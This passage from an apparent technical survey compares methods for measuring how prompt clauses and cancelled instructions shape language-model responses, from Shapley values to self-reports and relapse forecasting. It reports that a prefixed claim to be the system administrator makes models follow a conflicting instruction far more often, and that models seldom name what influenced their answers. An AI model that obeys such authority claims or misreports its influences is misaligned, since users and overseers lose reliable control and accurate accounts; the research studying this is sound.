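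A ContextCite weight describes a source's effect on one exact response. To measure effects on whether responses follow a clause, a developer can instead sample one response for each random copy and replace the probability with the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. Every response then helps estimate every clause's effect. Suppose the pass rate is near 0.5 and the developer wants to estimate the effects of 20 clauses, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Removing one clause at a time takes 200 responses for each of 21 prompts, or 4,200 responses. If coin tosses decide which clauses each copy keeps, 400 responses are enough, because about 200 come from prompts with any given clause and about 200 from prompts without it.

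However, those 400 responses measure a clause's effect when about half of the other clauses are missing, which may differ from its effect in the real conversation. Leaving out each clause with a probability of only 10% stays closer to the real prompt but takes about 1,100 responses for the same precision. Both figures assume that the clauses' effects are additive.

LASSO assumes that most weights are zero. This is reasonable for a single checker, because few clauses affect whether, for example, an update ends with "Questions to Dana". It is less plausible for a whole response, because every clause in force should help shape it.

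### Dividing credit among overlapping clauses

Effects don't add up when clauses duplicate each other. Suppose a user asks for an update of at most 100 words, repeats the limit two messages later, and also asks the model to leave out background. In this invented example, the share of updates that keep to the limit depends on which of the three clauses are in the prompt:

| Clauses in the prompt | Updates of at most 100 words |
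|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Background request only | 30% |
| One or both limits | 60% |
| One or both limits, and the background request | 90% |

Leave-one-out, which removes one clause at a time, gives each limit an effect of zero, because the remaining copy has the same effect, and gives the background request an effect of 0.30. The three effects add up to 0.30, although the clauses together raise the pass rate by 0.90.

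The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, accounts for the whole 0.90. Imagine adding the clauses to the prompt one by one, in every possible order, and crediting each clause with the rise in the pass rate when it goes in. Whichever limit goes in first earns 0.60 and the other earns nothing, so each averages 0.30 over the six orders. The background request earns 0.30 in every order. In general, with n clauses and v(S) for the pass rate when only the clauses in S are present, clause i has the value

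φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that lacks clause i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the clauses in S come before clause i.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine three properties of Shapley values. The values add up to the total gain, clauses that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit, and a clause that never changes anything gets zero. Leave-one-out has only the last two properties, and its total can also be too high. If a user writes "sign with my initials" and, elsewhere, "my initials are DK", removing either clause stops the model from signing "DK". Leave-one-out then credits each clause with the full effect of 1, for a total of 2, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

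However, Shapley values are a poor guide to which clauses can be deleted. In the example, all three clauses have a value of 0.30, but deleting one limit has no effect, deleting the background request causes a drop of 0.30, and deleting both limits causes a drop of 0.60. A developer who wants to shorten the prompt needs to run leave-one-out and also test removing the suspected duplicates together.

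For a withdrawn clause, the two measures can differ even more. In the earlier `sanitize_args` example, 40% of solutions defined the cancelled function. The rate was 10% without the original request, 95% without the cancellation and 0% without either. The request's Shapley value is 0.625, the average of its effect with the cancellation present (0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30) and with it absent (0.95 − 0 = 0.95). The cancellation's value is −0.225, the average of −0.55 with the request present and 0.10 with it absent. The two values add up to the observed rate of 0.40. But the 0.95 comes from conversations in which the user never cancelled anything, so 0.30 is still the right figure for predicting what removing the old request would achieve now.

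A linear model has a similar weakness. Fitted to all eight combinations of the three clauses, it starts at 0.15 and adds 0.30 for each clause present. It predicts a pass rate of 105% for the full prompt, and 75% with one limit removed, when the true rate is 90%. More data would not help, since the fit already uses the exact rates.

These weights are Banzhaf values, which average a clause's effect over all combinations of the other clauses, counting each combination equally. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) computes them exactly for the four fields of a structured prompt. KernelSHAP, another regression method, weights the combinations differently to produce Shapley values. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), an accurate estimate can take thousands of model evaluations per input.

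### What the cheaper versions give up

Exact Shapley values for n clauses require a pass rate for every combination of clauses, or 2ⁿ prompts. Ten clauses have 1,024 combinations, so sampling 20 responses to each takes 20,480 responses. Naudot and colleagues' first way to reduce the number of calls is to store the result for each combination, since the formula uses it many times. Without storage, the number of calls is about n times larger, and the values may not add up to the total because repeated calls can return different answers.

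Naudot and colleagues warn that storing a single response per combination makes the model look less random than it is. A developer can instead store each combination's pass rate over 20 responses. The values then add up exactly and still reflect the model's randomness.

Their second way to reduce the number of prompts is a sliding window. They compute Shapley values among a few neighbouring clauses, say three, while all the others stay in the prompt. They then move the window along by one clause, repeat, and average each clause's results. With three-clause windows, ten clauses need at most 64 prompts. Two duplicates at opposite ends of the list never share a window, though, so both would still get zero. The list need not follow the order of the conversation, so the developer can put suspected duplicates next to each other.

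Naudot and colleagues compared these versions through OpenAI's API, using GPT-4.1 mini and descriptions of patients with four to ten symptoms. They scored each combination of symptoms by how similar the model's answer was to its answer to the full description. The version with stored results agreed most consistently with the full calculation, followed by the window of three and then leave-one-out, which fluctuated. The full calculation used randomly sampled answers, so some of the disagreement must be noise. The test still shows that the whole procedure works with only text from an API and a separate model to measure similarity.

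Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*SkillShapley*, 2026) came closer to measuring the influence of clauses. They divided three "skills" (files of step-by-step instructions for agents) into 9, 10 and 11 blocks and ran every combination of blocks on three test tasks. Many blocks had the same leave-one-out score but different Shapley values. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate fastest.

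The comparison favours Shapley values in two ways. First, with three pass-or-fail tasks, a leave-one-out score can take only seven values, so some blocks must tie when there are nine or more. Second, the success rate after each removal was averaged over all the combinations that lacked the removed blocks, which is closer to the averaging inside the Shapley value than to deleting a block from an otherwise complete file.

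To save runs, Liu and colleagues choose each new combination for the information it should add about the most uncertain blocks. Their budget is 3n² combinations, so ten blocks need 300 instead of all 1,024. They describe the result as a biased approximation meant for ranking blocks, not for reporting exact values.

Sampling random orders is a simpler shortcut. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control, reports that L orders of N parts take L(N + 1) evaluations. In simulated games with known answers, 128 orders kept the average error below 0.03. Unless the developer reuses results for repeated combinations, 128 orders of ten clauses would take 1,408 evaluations, more than the exact calculation needs, and sampling would save evaluations only with 11 or more clauses.

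Leave-one-out is already cheap, but for very long prompts even one call per part is a lot. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved how many calls it takes to estimate all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε. The number grows as

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and does not depend on the length of the prompt, except that it never needs to exceed one call per part. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 14 times as many calls. The result assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order effects of weakening parts of the prompt die away quickly. Under the same assumption, they proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

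Their algorithm partially masks tokens inside the model and computes gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, so it is not a black-box method. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B. The lower limit still matters to developers who use an API, because they have weaker access and noisier measurements. For a ledger of a dozen clauses, removing each one in turn remains the sensible choice.

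### Comparing responses without a checker

Sometimes nobody can write a checker for a clause, or the developer doesn't know what change to expect. It is still possible to test whether the clause changes the responses at all. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this for single words and call the method distribution-based sensitivity analysis. Applied to a clause, it works as follows:

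1. Sample 20 responses to the full prompt and 20 to the prompt with the clause neutralised.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Measure the distances between responses to the same prompt. These show how much responses vary anyway.
4. Measure the distances between responses to different prompts.
5. Take twice the average distance across the prompts and subtract the average distance within each. The result is called the energy distance.

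If the average distance is 0.30 between responses to different prompts and 0.20 and 0.22 between responses to the same prompt, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.22) = 0.18. A clause with no effect should give a result near zero. To get a p-value, the developer can shuffle the 40 responses between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones. The shuffling has to move whole responses because the 40 responses form 780 pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

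This method requires only sampled responses and an embedding model. Testing 20 clauses takes 420 responses if every clause is compared with the same set of responses to the full prompt. Rauba and colleagues replaced words with close neighbours instead of removing them, so their scores measure sensitivity to small changes in wording. They note that the same comparison works for any change to the input.

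The energy distance shows how far the responses moved, but not in which direction. If a user asks for a friendlier tone, the responses may become friendlier, become stiffer, or only gain a sentence promising to be friendly, and all three would register as a shift. The distance can also miss an instruction's effect, because an empty `audit_log` function may hardly move the embedding of a long program. A developer can check for this by deleting the function from a few solutions and measuring how far their embeddings move.

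Even meaningless text can shift a model's responses. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions and inserted "lorem ipsum" filler before the second. The filler changed which instruction the models followed, in different directions for different models, and some responses used it as a heading. If removing a clause shifts the responses, that is therefore weak evidence that the model had obeyed the clause. The developer should at least compare the shift with the one from removing an irrelevant sentence of similar length, as Zhu did for pass rates with placebo clauses.

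A model judge can supply the missing direction by scoring how well each response satisfies the clause, but its inconsistency adds noise. *MaxShapley* (2025) found this a problem when a judge scored a newly generated answer for every combination of sources. It instead splits the displayed answer into key points and has the judge rate how well each source supports each point. It then calculates Shapley values from these ratings, without generating more answers.

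That is more stable, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused it. Support ratings only measure whether a response matches an instruction, so they can't replace ablation here.

### Setting two instructions against each other

Removing an instruction reveals little when the model would comply without it, but adding a contradictory instruction can show how strongly the original influences the response. Geng and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as summarising the benefits of renewable energy only in bullet points or only in a single paragraph. They put both instructions in one message, tested both orders, and had a judge classify each response by whether it followed the first instruction, the second, both or neither. The judge matched the researchers' own labels on all 200 responses they checked.

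Without further cues, the five models tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, such as a claim to be the system administrator. Across 400 such phrases, the models followed only the second instruction 43% to 233% more often than with filler text in the same place, depending on the model. They did so in 74% to 85% of cases with the strongest phrases and in less than 2% with several of the weakest.

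For a ledger, the developer would add a contrary instruction to the prompt and count how often the model follows each one. Testing one pair takes 40 responses, 20 in each order, plus the judge's calls. The result measures the clause's strength against that contrary instruction, in that position and wording. It doesn't show how much the clause affects the next response, which will be generated without the contrary instruction. The test could still distinguish between two clauses that the model otherwise always follows, if it stops following one of them as soon as the user says something slightly different.

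The same four classes suit cancellations well, because a cancellation conflicts with an earlier request. The response may follow the request, the cancellation, both or neither. A solution that defines the cancelled function under a comment saying it was removed belongs under "both".

### Sampling new responses or scoring a fixed one

ContextCite computes the probability of a response that already exists, and so does log-likelihood leave-one-out. For a response y of |y| tokens and a prompt x, the score of part i is

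sᵢ = (1/|y|) × [ ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | x without i) ]

This is the average fall in log-probability per token when the part is missing. It requires no sampling, so each part takes one pass through the model and the result has almost no random error. But the average can hide a local effect. If removing an old request makes only the lines that define `audit_log` 55 times less likely, the total log-probability falls by 4, which is a score of 0.02 for a 200-token response. ContextCite can also score a selected passage alone, given the text before it, which works much better for a withdrawn function.

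In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores find the cause of an agent's action. Language models labelled one main cause in each of 1,351 records of agents at work. Leave-one-out ranked that cause first in 53.7% of cases. A method that reveals the record step by step and credits each step with the resulting rise in probability did so in 36.9%.

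Leave-one-out found about 92% of the causes that came immediately before the action, but only about 30% of those further back. It did worst on ordinary actions that carried out the user's task, where it ranked a more distant cause first only 12.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the step-by-step method. This is probably because the agent's intermediate steps restate the user's request, so removing the original changes little. The same applies to an instruction from many turns ago, so a low score for it is weak evidence that it has no influence.

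Many commercial APIs rule out these methods. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families from its experiments because neither gave users any token probabilities. Other providers return probabilities for a few likely next tokens, which is enough to compare "yes" with "no" but usually not to score a long response. The table shows what each method requires for ten clauses, assuming 20 responses per prompt for methods that sample.

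| Method | Access | Calls for ten clauses | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with checkers | Samples | 220 | Change in pass rate if this clause alone goes |
| Random combinations with checkers | Samples | About 400 for a standard deviation of 0.05 | Average change with about half of the other clauses missing |
| Exact Shapley values | Samples | 20,480 | Clause's share of the total change in pass rate |
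| Shapley values in windows of three | Samples | Up to 1,280 | Approximate share, blind to duplicates outside the window |
| Distribution-based sensitivity analysis | Samples and an embedding model | 220 | Size of the shift in the responses, without direction |
| Directive competition | Samples and a judge | 400, with one opponent per clause | Strength against one chosen opponent |
| Log-likelihood leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed response | 11 | Change in the probability of that exact response |
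| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed response | 32 in its example with 98 sources | Weight in a linear model of that response's log-odds |
| Sketching | Gradients and partial masking | Depends on the permitted error, at most about one per clause | Estimate of every leave-one-out value |

### Using an open model as a stand-in

A developer without access to a commercial model's probabilities could compute the scores on an open model and assume they also hold for the commercial one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this idea on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds of the answer changed. For each pair of models, they then calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's changes that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

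The median r² between models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The models agreed much more on their answers, with a median of 0.718, so similar answers do not guarantee similar reasons. Between open and closed models, the median for sentences was 0.404, and the best pair reached 0.555. Noise explains little of the disagreement, because repeated measurements of the same models agreed at 0.913 or better.

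Rauba and colleagues found even less agreement in a small test with one medical prompt. They ranked the prompt's words by influence in each of seven models. The rank correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and at most 0.44 for any pair.

A stand-in works better for finding the single most important sentence. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence with the most words in common was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An open model might therefore help decide which clauses to test first on the commercial model, although these experiments covered only classification questions, not instructions about form or behaviour.

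Another possible stand-in is a simpler model built from the language model's internal states. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses those states to find the most similar passages in the context, then predicts each word of the response from them. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for such a predictor, but they describe the predictor, not the language model.

A small open model is an especially doubtful substitute when instructions have been withdrawn, because in Zhu's tests Qwen3-8B often went back to following them, while the stronger Qwen3-max never did.

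## Cheaper signals: asking the model, its confidence and its internal states

A probe that draws 20 responses to each of two prompts makes 40 calls to test a single clause, which is too slow and expensive to repeat before every reply in a live chat. The signals below need at most one extra call, but some require more than black-box access.

| Signal | How a developer gets it | Black-box access enough? |
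|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Ask the model which instructions its response depended on | Yes |
| Self-prediction | Ask the model how it would respond if the prompt changed | Yes |
| Self-written rule list | Ask the model to list the rules in force before it answers | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely it is to comply | Yes |
| Perplexity | Calculate how unexpected the prompt is from token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
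| Hidden-state classifier | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | No |
| Conversation forecast | Train a separate model on records of past conversations | Yes |

### Asking what an answer depended on

Zhou and colleagues tested self-report on factual questions. They told the model to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They compared this line with the result of their removal test, which generates four new answers without the suggestion. An adopted suggestion counts as influential if at most one new answer still matches, and as non-influential if at least three do. A suggestion the model never adopted also counts as non-influential.

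Balanced accuracy here averages the share of influential suggestions a model names and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out, so a model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%), named at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

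A clearer question doesn't solve this. When the prompt asked only for information whose removal would have changed the answer, Qwen3-8B improved by 0.04 to 0.07 and two other open models didn't improve.

Training helped much more. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, replaces the final line with what the removal test found, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This raised four open models' scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger and harder set of questions given to the frontier models, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well ahead of the frontier models. But a developer with only black-box access can't train the model this way.

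The part of the output that training targets also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. A model may therefore acknowledge an influence in its reasoning but not in its answer, and the commercial models in this study didn't return their reasoning.

A developer can often detect influence without a self-report. When the suggested answer was wrong, the model would rarely have given it unprompted, so checking whether the answer matched the suggestion scored 0.94 to 0.99. When the suggestion was correct, the same check scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, because they would often have given that answer anyway.

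Clauses differ in the same way. Models almost never write an empty `audit_log` unasked, so finding one in a draft is strong evidence that something in the prompt caused it. A self-report would be more useful for a friendly tone, because the model might have used one anyway. But the comparable case here is when an answer agreed with the suggestion, and there the frontier models again scored at most 0.66 and the trained ones 0.69 to 0.75.

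### Where trained self-reports still fail

Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, but training hardly improved self-reports about information placed there, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.62 to 0.63. In one version, a note in the system prompt stated an answer to the question. The trained model nearly always followed the note, even when it was wrong, but named it in only 2% of the cases where it was influential. The training examples included no system-prompt notes, so broader training might help, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

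Frontier models varied widely in how often they named such notes. When an answer key in the system prompt influenced the response, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of cases, while GPT-5 named it in none of eight. But when the note was neutral, Gemini named it almost every time, whether or not it had influenced the response.

Conversations also contain many clauses at once, and the three trained models tested scored only 0.75 to 0.79 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, so training a model to report one kind of influence can make it less reliable about others. None of this training covered withdrawn instructions.

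Even a trained model's reports would be hard to use if a withdrawn clause rarely influenced responses. The trained Qwen3-8B missed 14% of the suggestions that influenced it and wrongly reported 14% of the others as influential. At these error rates, if a withdrawn clause influenced 1% of responses, only about one in 17 reports of influence would be correct.

For a single suggestion, one extra response is a better use of the money than self-report. Zhou and colleagues found that one new answer without the suggestion reproduced the labels based on four such answers with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is optimistic because the one answer was among the four. The method also works because the answers are stable, since a model usually either knows a trivia answer or doesn't. Relapses vary more from one response to the next, so a single pair of responses can easily miss them. Self-report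 still has one advantage, since a single line can cover every clause, while removal takes at least one new response for each.

### Asking for a prediction

A developer can also ask the model, before it responds, which parts of the prompt will influence its answer. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark of such questions in August 2026. In its component-attribution task, another model divides a prompt into three parts. The researchers remove each part separately and record how often the answer changes. They then ask the tested model which part would change its answer most if removed.

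Claude Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other places two. The prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Opus answered 1 in all five samples, which is correct but doesn't follow the instruction. Removing the instruction changed none of the answers, but removing the request for hours changed all five, mostly to 60. When asked which part of the prompt mattered most, Opus chose the instruction it hadn't followed.

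Six frontier models averaged 0.812 on this task, which sounds good for a choice among three options. But the scoring accepts any of the tied parts when several have the same effect. If removing any part leaves the answer unchanged, every choice is correct. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common correct choice without looking at the example. The difference is the model's skill:

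skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

Zero skill means the model's answers are no more accurate than that fixed guess. On component attribution, three untrained open models had skill scores of −0.026 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.030 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.032 (GPT-OSS-20B). Part of Llama's negative score may come from badly formatted answers, which count as wrong. The average of 0.812 has no dummy score subtracted, so it can't show how much the frontier models' answers depended on the particular prompt.

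Training on component attribution raised GPT-OSS-20B's skill at the task to 0.137 and Qwen3-8B's to 0.074, but left Llama's at about zero. GPT-OSS-20B gained just as much skill at component attribution from training on a different task. When it was trained on all the tasks together, 62% of its overall improvement came from giving more answers in the required format.

Another task is closer to estimating adherence, because the model predicts how often its own responses would have a certain feature. For one coding problem, Opus 4.7 put the chance that its solution would call a built-in function such as `max` at 92%, but only one of five solutions did. Each answer's score is 1 minus the squared error, so always answering 50% would score at least 0.75. The six frontier models averaged 0.767.

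When asked what will affect their response, models seem to describe how they ought to respond. In a word problem about two people's weights, Zeng and colleagues added a note giving one weight as 497 pounds, although the problem implied 498. The note changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked beforehand, both models predicted that the note would make no difference, because it contradicted the problem and they would rely on the calculation. Similarly, a model could say that a cancelled request has no effect because it no longer applies.

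A model doesn't always predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but when Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the useful information is available without asking the model. They trained a classifier to predict whether an adopted suggestion was influential, using only the question and the suggested answer. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning that it scored the influential case higher than the non-influential one in 78% of pairs (0.5 is chance). Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87. With the suggestion's correctness as an additional input, however, the classifier reached 0.91 without the statement, and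 including the statement added only 0.03. A developer who wants a quick guess about a clause therefore has no strong reason to ask the model that will write the response, and could ask a more capable one.

### Listing the rules and following them

A third way to question the model is to have it list the rules in force. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, Llama-3.1-8B listed them correctly on only 0.3% of turns, and writing the lists raised its relapse rate from 10.9% to 16.2%. The share of conversations with no broken clause or relapse fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

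A correct list is not much better as a warning signal. The trained model's lists were right on 92% of turns in familiar conversations, but its relapse rate was 25.8%, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model in the same series of tests. Earlier in training, 98% of its lists were correct and its relapse rate was 28.1%. The model can correctly list that the user cancelled the bullet points and still use them in the summary below the list.

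Writing the list probably didn't cause the relapses. A version of the model trained on the same kind of conversations without lists also relapsed more than the untrained model, at 22.8%. The list did seem to help with clauses still in force, since the trained model's persistence was 93.7% when it wrote a list first and 85.5% when it answered directly. On a second set of conversations, which included new kinds of clause, its relapse rate was 24.6% with or without the list.

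The clearest evidence that these are separate abilities comes from a later round of training that targeted relapse. It cut the relapse rate by a factor of six, to 4.2%, while the share of correct lists fell slightly, to 89.3%.

A developer can still use the list to look for misunderstandings. If the user writes "never mind the formatting" and the model's list keeps the word limit but drops the bullets, the developer can check that interpretation against the ledger. Once the list and the ledger agree, the list doesn't help predict whether the response will follow a cancelled instruction again. Statements made after the response have the same weakness, as in Zhu's example of a cancelled function under a comment that it had been removed.

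### Confidence, perplexity and hidden states

Researchers also look for signals that predict whether a model will follow its instructions at all. This is hard because small changes in wording can change the outcome. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, collected ten closely related versions of each of 541 prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only about 78%. For Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

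They tried three remedies: predicting failures, training the model further, and generating several responses and rejecting those that fail. The last worked best, lifting Qwen3-4B above Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the most reliable open model in their comparison. This suggests that it is better to spend extra computation on responses that a checker can test than to try to predict the result from the prompt.

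The simplest prediction is the model's stated confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, and even showed them the correct answer first. The stated confidence of the three untrained open models had skill scores of −0.048, −0.028 and 0.012, which made it about as useful as giving every question the model's average success rate.

Confidence can also test influence indirectly, because a model that can't answer a question on its own is more likely to have taken its answer from the user. Zhou and colleagues asked untrained models whether they knew the answer and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, the best balanced accuracy on the two larger question sets was 0.66, even with the cut-off chosen on the same data. This version also needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't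 return.

Perplexity uses the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. For a prompt of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Calculating perplexity takes one pass through the model and no generation. But it averages over all the tokens, so in a long conversation it can hide a change in one message. Suppose a cancelling message has 20 tokens in a prompt of 2,000, and new wording makes each of them 2.7 times less likely. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises by only about 1%, even if the new wording determines whether the model obeys the cancellation. A developer could score the message separately, but the model won't necessarily disobey a sentence because it is unusual.

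A hidden-state classifier has more information to use. The developer runs many prompts through an open model, saves its internal activations just before it starts to write, and records whether each response passed the checker. A small classifier then learns to predict the result from the activations. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, because it uses activations from the pass over the prompt that the model has to make anyway. But it needs new labelled examples for each new model, and it requires access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models.

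When Guo and colleagues' models answered with an outdated value, a classifier could still read the current value from the internal state. A classifier that detects whether the model has registered a cancellation could therefore miss an imminent relapse. To predict relapses, the classifier should learn from examples labelled by whether the model actually relapsed, but a model that seldom relapses will provide few positive examples.

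All three signals, as described here, predict whether a response will comply with an instruction. Even a perfect prediction would only estimate adherence, not the instruction's incremental effect on the response.

### Forecasting from the conversation so far

The conversation may contain warning signs that an outside program can read. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a dialogue about a task such as booking a hotel will fail. The system reads a record of what the user wants after each turn, such as "area: north, price: cheap", much like a ledger of clauses. One part tracks how the record changes, for example how often the user revises the same detail or contradicts an earlier one. Another part reads the record as text, and a small network combines the two into a risk score.

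With records known to be correct, the system reached an AUROC of 0.741 on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which people played the booking system. The AUROC fell to 0.617 when a language model generated the records. Any forecast based on a ledger could depend just as much on the ledger's quality. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.49 and 0.53, close to chance, when asked to make the forecast directly.

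Forecasts improved as the dialogue went on. With correct records, AUROC was 0.666 after a quarter of the dialogue, 0.811 after three-quarters and 0.819 at the end. To act on the score, a developer has to choose a threshold. The one Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose caught 54.0% of failing dialogues and gave false alarms 14.1% of the time. The same trained system scored 0.771 and 0.494 on two other collections of dialogues, so a developer would need to test it on the application's own conversations before relying on it.

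This method suits black-box use because it doesn't require access to the internals of the model that writes the responses. However, it needs past conversations labelled as successes or failures. It also scores the dialogue as a whole, so a developer can't use it to identify which clause is about to fail or whether a withdrawn clause still influences the response.

A developer with a ledger may get a similar warning by counting requests, without training anything. In Zhu's delayed scripts, Qwen3-8B relapsed far more often with eight added requests than with two. If the three loads Zhu tested are equally common, ranking conversations by the number of added requests gives an AUROC of about 0.76 for relapse. That figure depends on the wide range of loads and would be 0.5 if every conversation contained eight added requests. The two stronger models never relapsed in these scripts, so they had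 no failures to predict.

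## Testing whether the predictions hold

To find out whether a risk score predicts relapse, a developer has to record the score first and look at the model's behaviour afterwards. A sound test has five steps:

1. Write down how to calculate the score, how many turns later to look for a relapse (the horizon), and what result will count as success.
2. Score every conversation at the same point, for example when the user withdraws a clause.
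3. Let each conversation run on to the horizon without intervening.
4. Generate the response due at that point and have a checker decide whether it contains a relapse.
5. Compare the scores of the conversations that relapsed with the scores of those that did not.

Writing everything down first keeps the developer from choosing the best result afterwards. Three scores at three horizons give nine results, and the highest will be partly due to luck. Intervening before the horizon would also spoil the test, because a warning that led to a successful repair would look like a false alarm.

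### ReBIND's result

Zhu preregistered the main test, which required an AUROC of at least 0.70 at the farthest horizon, eight turns. The AUROC was 0.897, with a 95% interval from 0.829 to 0.963, so in about nine of every ten pairs of one relapsing and one clean dialogue, the relapsing one scored higher. At the two nearer horizons the AUROC was 0.915 and 0.831, so it did not decline steadily with distance.

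The test covered 134 dialogues with Qwen3-8B, two for each of the 67 programming tasks. Each pair evidently uses the scripts with five added requests, one with an immediate cancellation and the other with a delayed one.

The paper leaves unclear which quantity served as the risk score. Zhu calls it the probe's "diagnosis-time signal", and elsewhere a running estimate, but gives no formula. It could be the share of sampled solutions that define the cancelled function, the fall in that share when neutral text replaces the old request, or the posterior probability that one of these exceeds some limit. The first two should be nearly equal in Zhu's scripts, because solutions almost never contain the function unless the prompt mentions it. They could differ widely for a withdrawn request for a friendly tone, so a developer who wants to reuse the method has to pick one quantity and test it again.

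### Why the interval counts tasks

The two dialogues on a task share the problem statement and the names of the helper functions, so if one relapses, the other is more likely to relapse too. Treating the 134 dialogues as independent would make the interval too narrow. Zhu therefore drew 67 tasks at random with replacement, kept both dialogues of each task drawn, recalculated the AUROC, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

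Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the same correction to an average of n scores:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products cancel out and the correction disappears. If the scores within a group always agree, each group counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 with the correction and 0.44 without it. Zhu's groups contain only two dialogues, so the correction could widen the interval for an average by at most a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

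The interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks. It does not show how the score would perform with another model, programming language or kind of clause.

### Prediction or repeat measurement

Zhu's scripts contain no model replies. Between scoring and the horizon, the prompt gains only a few unrelated user messages, which had no detectable effect on the relapse rate. The probe samples solutions from a prompt, and the later outcome is one more solution from almost the same prompt. The probe probably predicts later relapse largely because both reflect the same relapse rate, though Zhu did not test this.

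An invented example shows that repeat measurement alone can produce a result like Zhu's. Suppose a fifth of dialogues relapse 90% of the time, the rest relapse 5% of the time, and these rates never change. On average, 22% of responses relapse, close to the rate in Zhu's test. Ten samples are enough to tell the two kinds of dialogue apart almost every time. A score that only tells them apart has an AUROC of 0.90.

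*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from research on coding agents. The researchers studied 6,727 runs in which 17 models attempted the same tasks several times. They predicted whether each run would fail using only the failure rate of the same model's other runs on that task. This gave an AUROC of 0.894, and adding features of the current run raised it only to 0.923.

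The problem is older than language models. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examined programs that infer a person's mood from phone data. Guessing that each person is always in their own average mood can explain over 80% of the variation in some mood measures. About 77% of the studies reviewed compared their programs only with weaker guesses that ignored each person's usual state.

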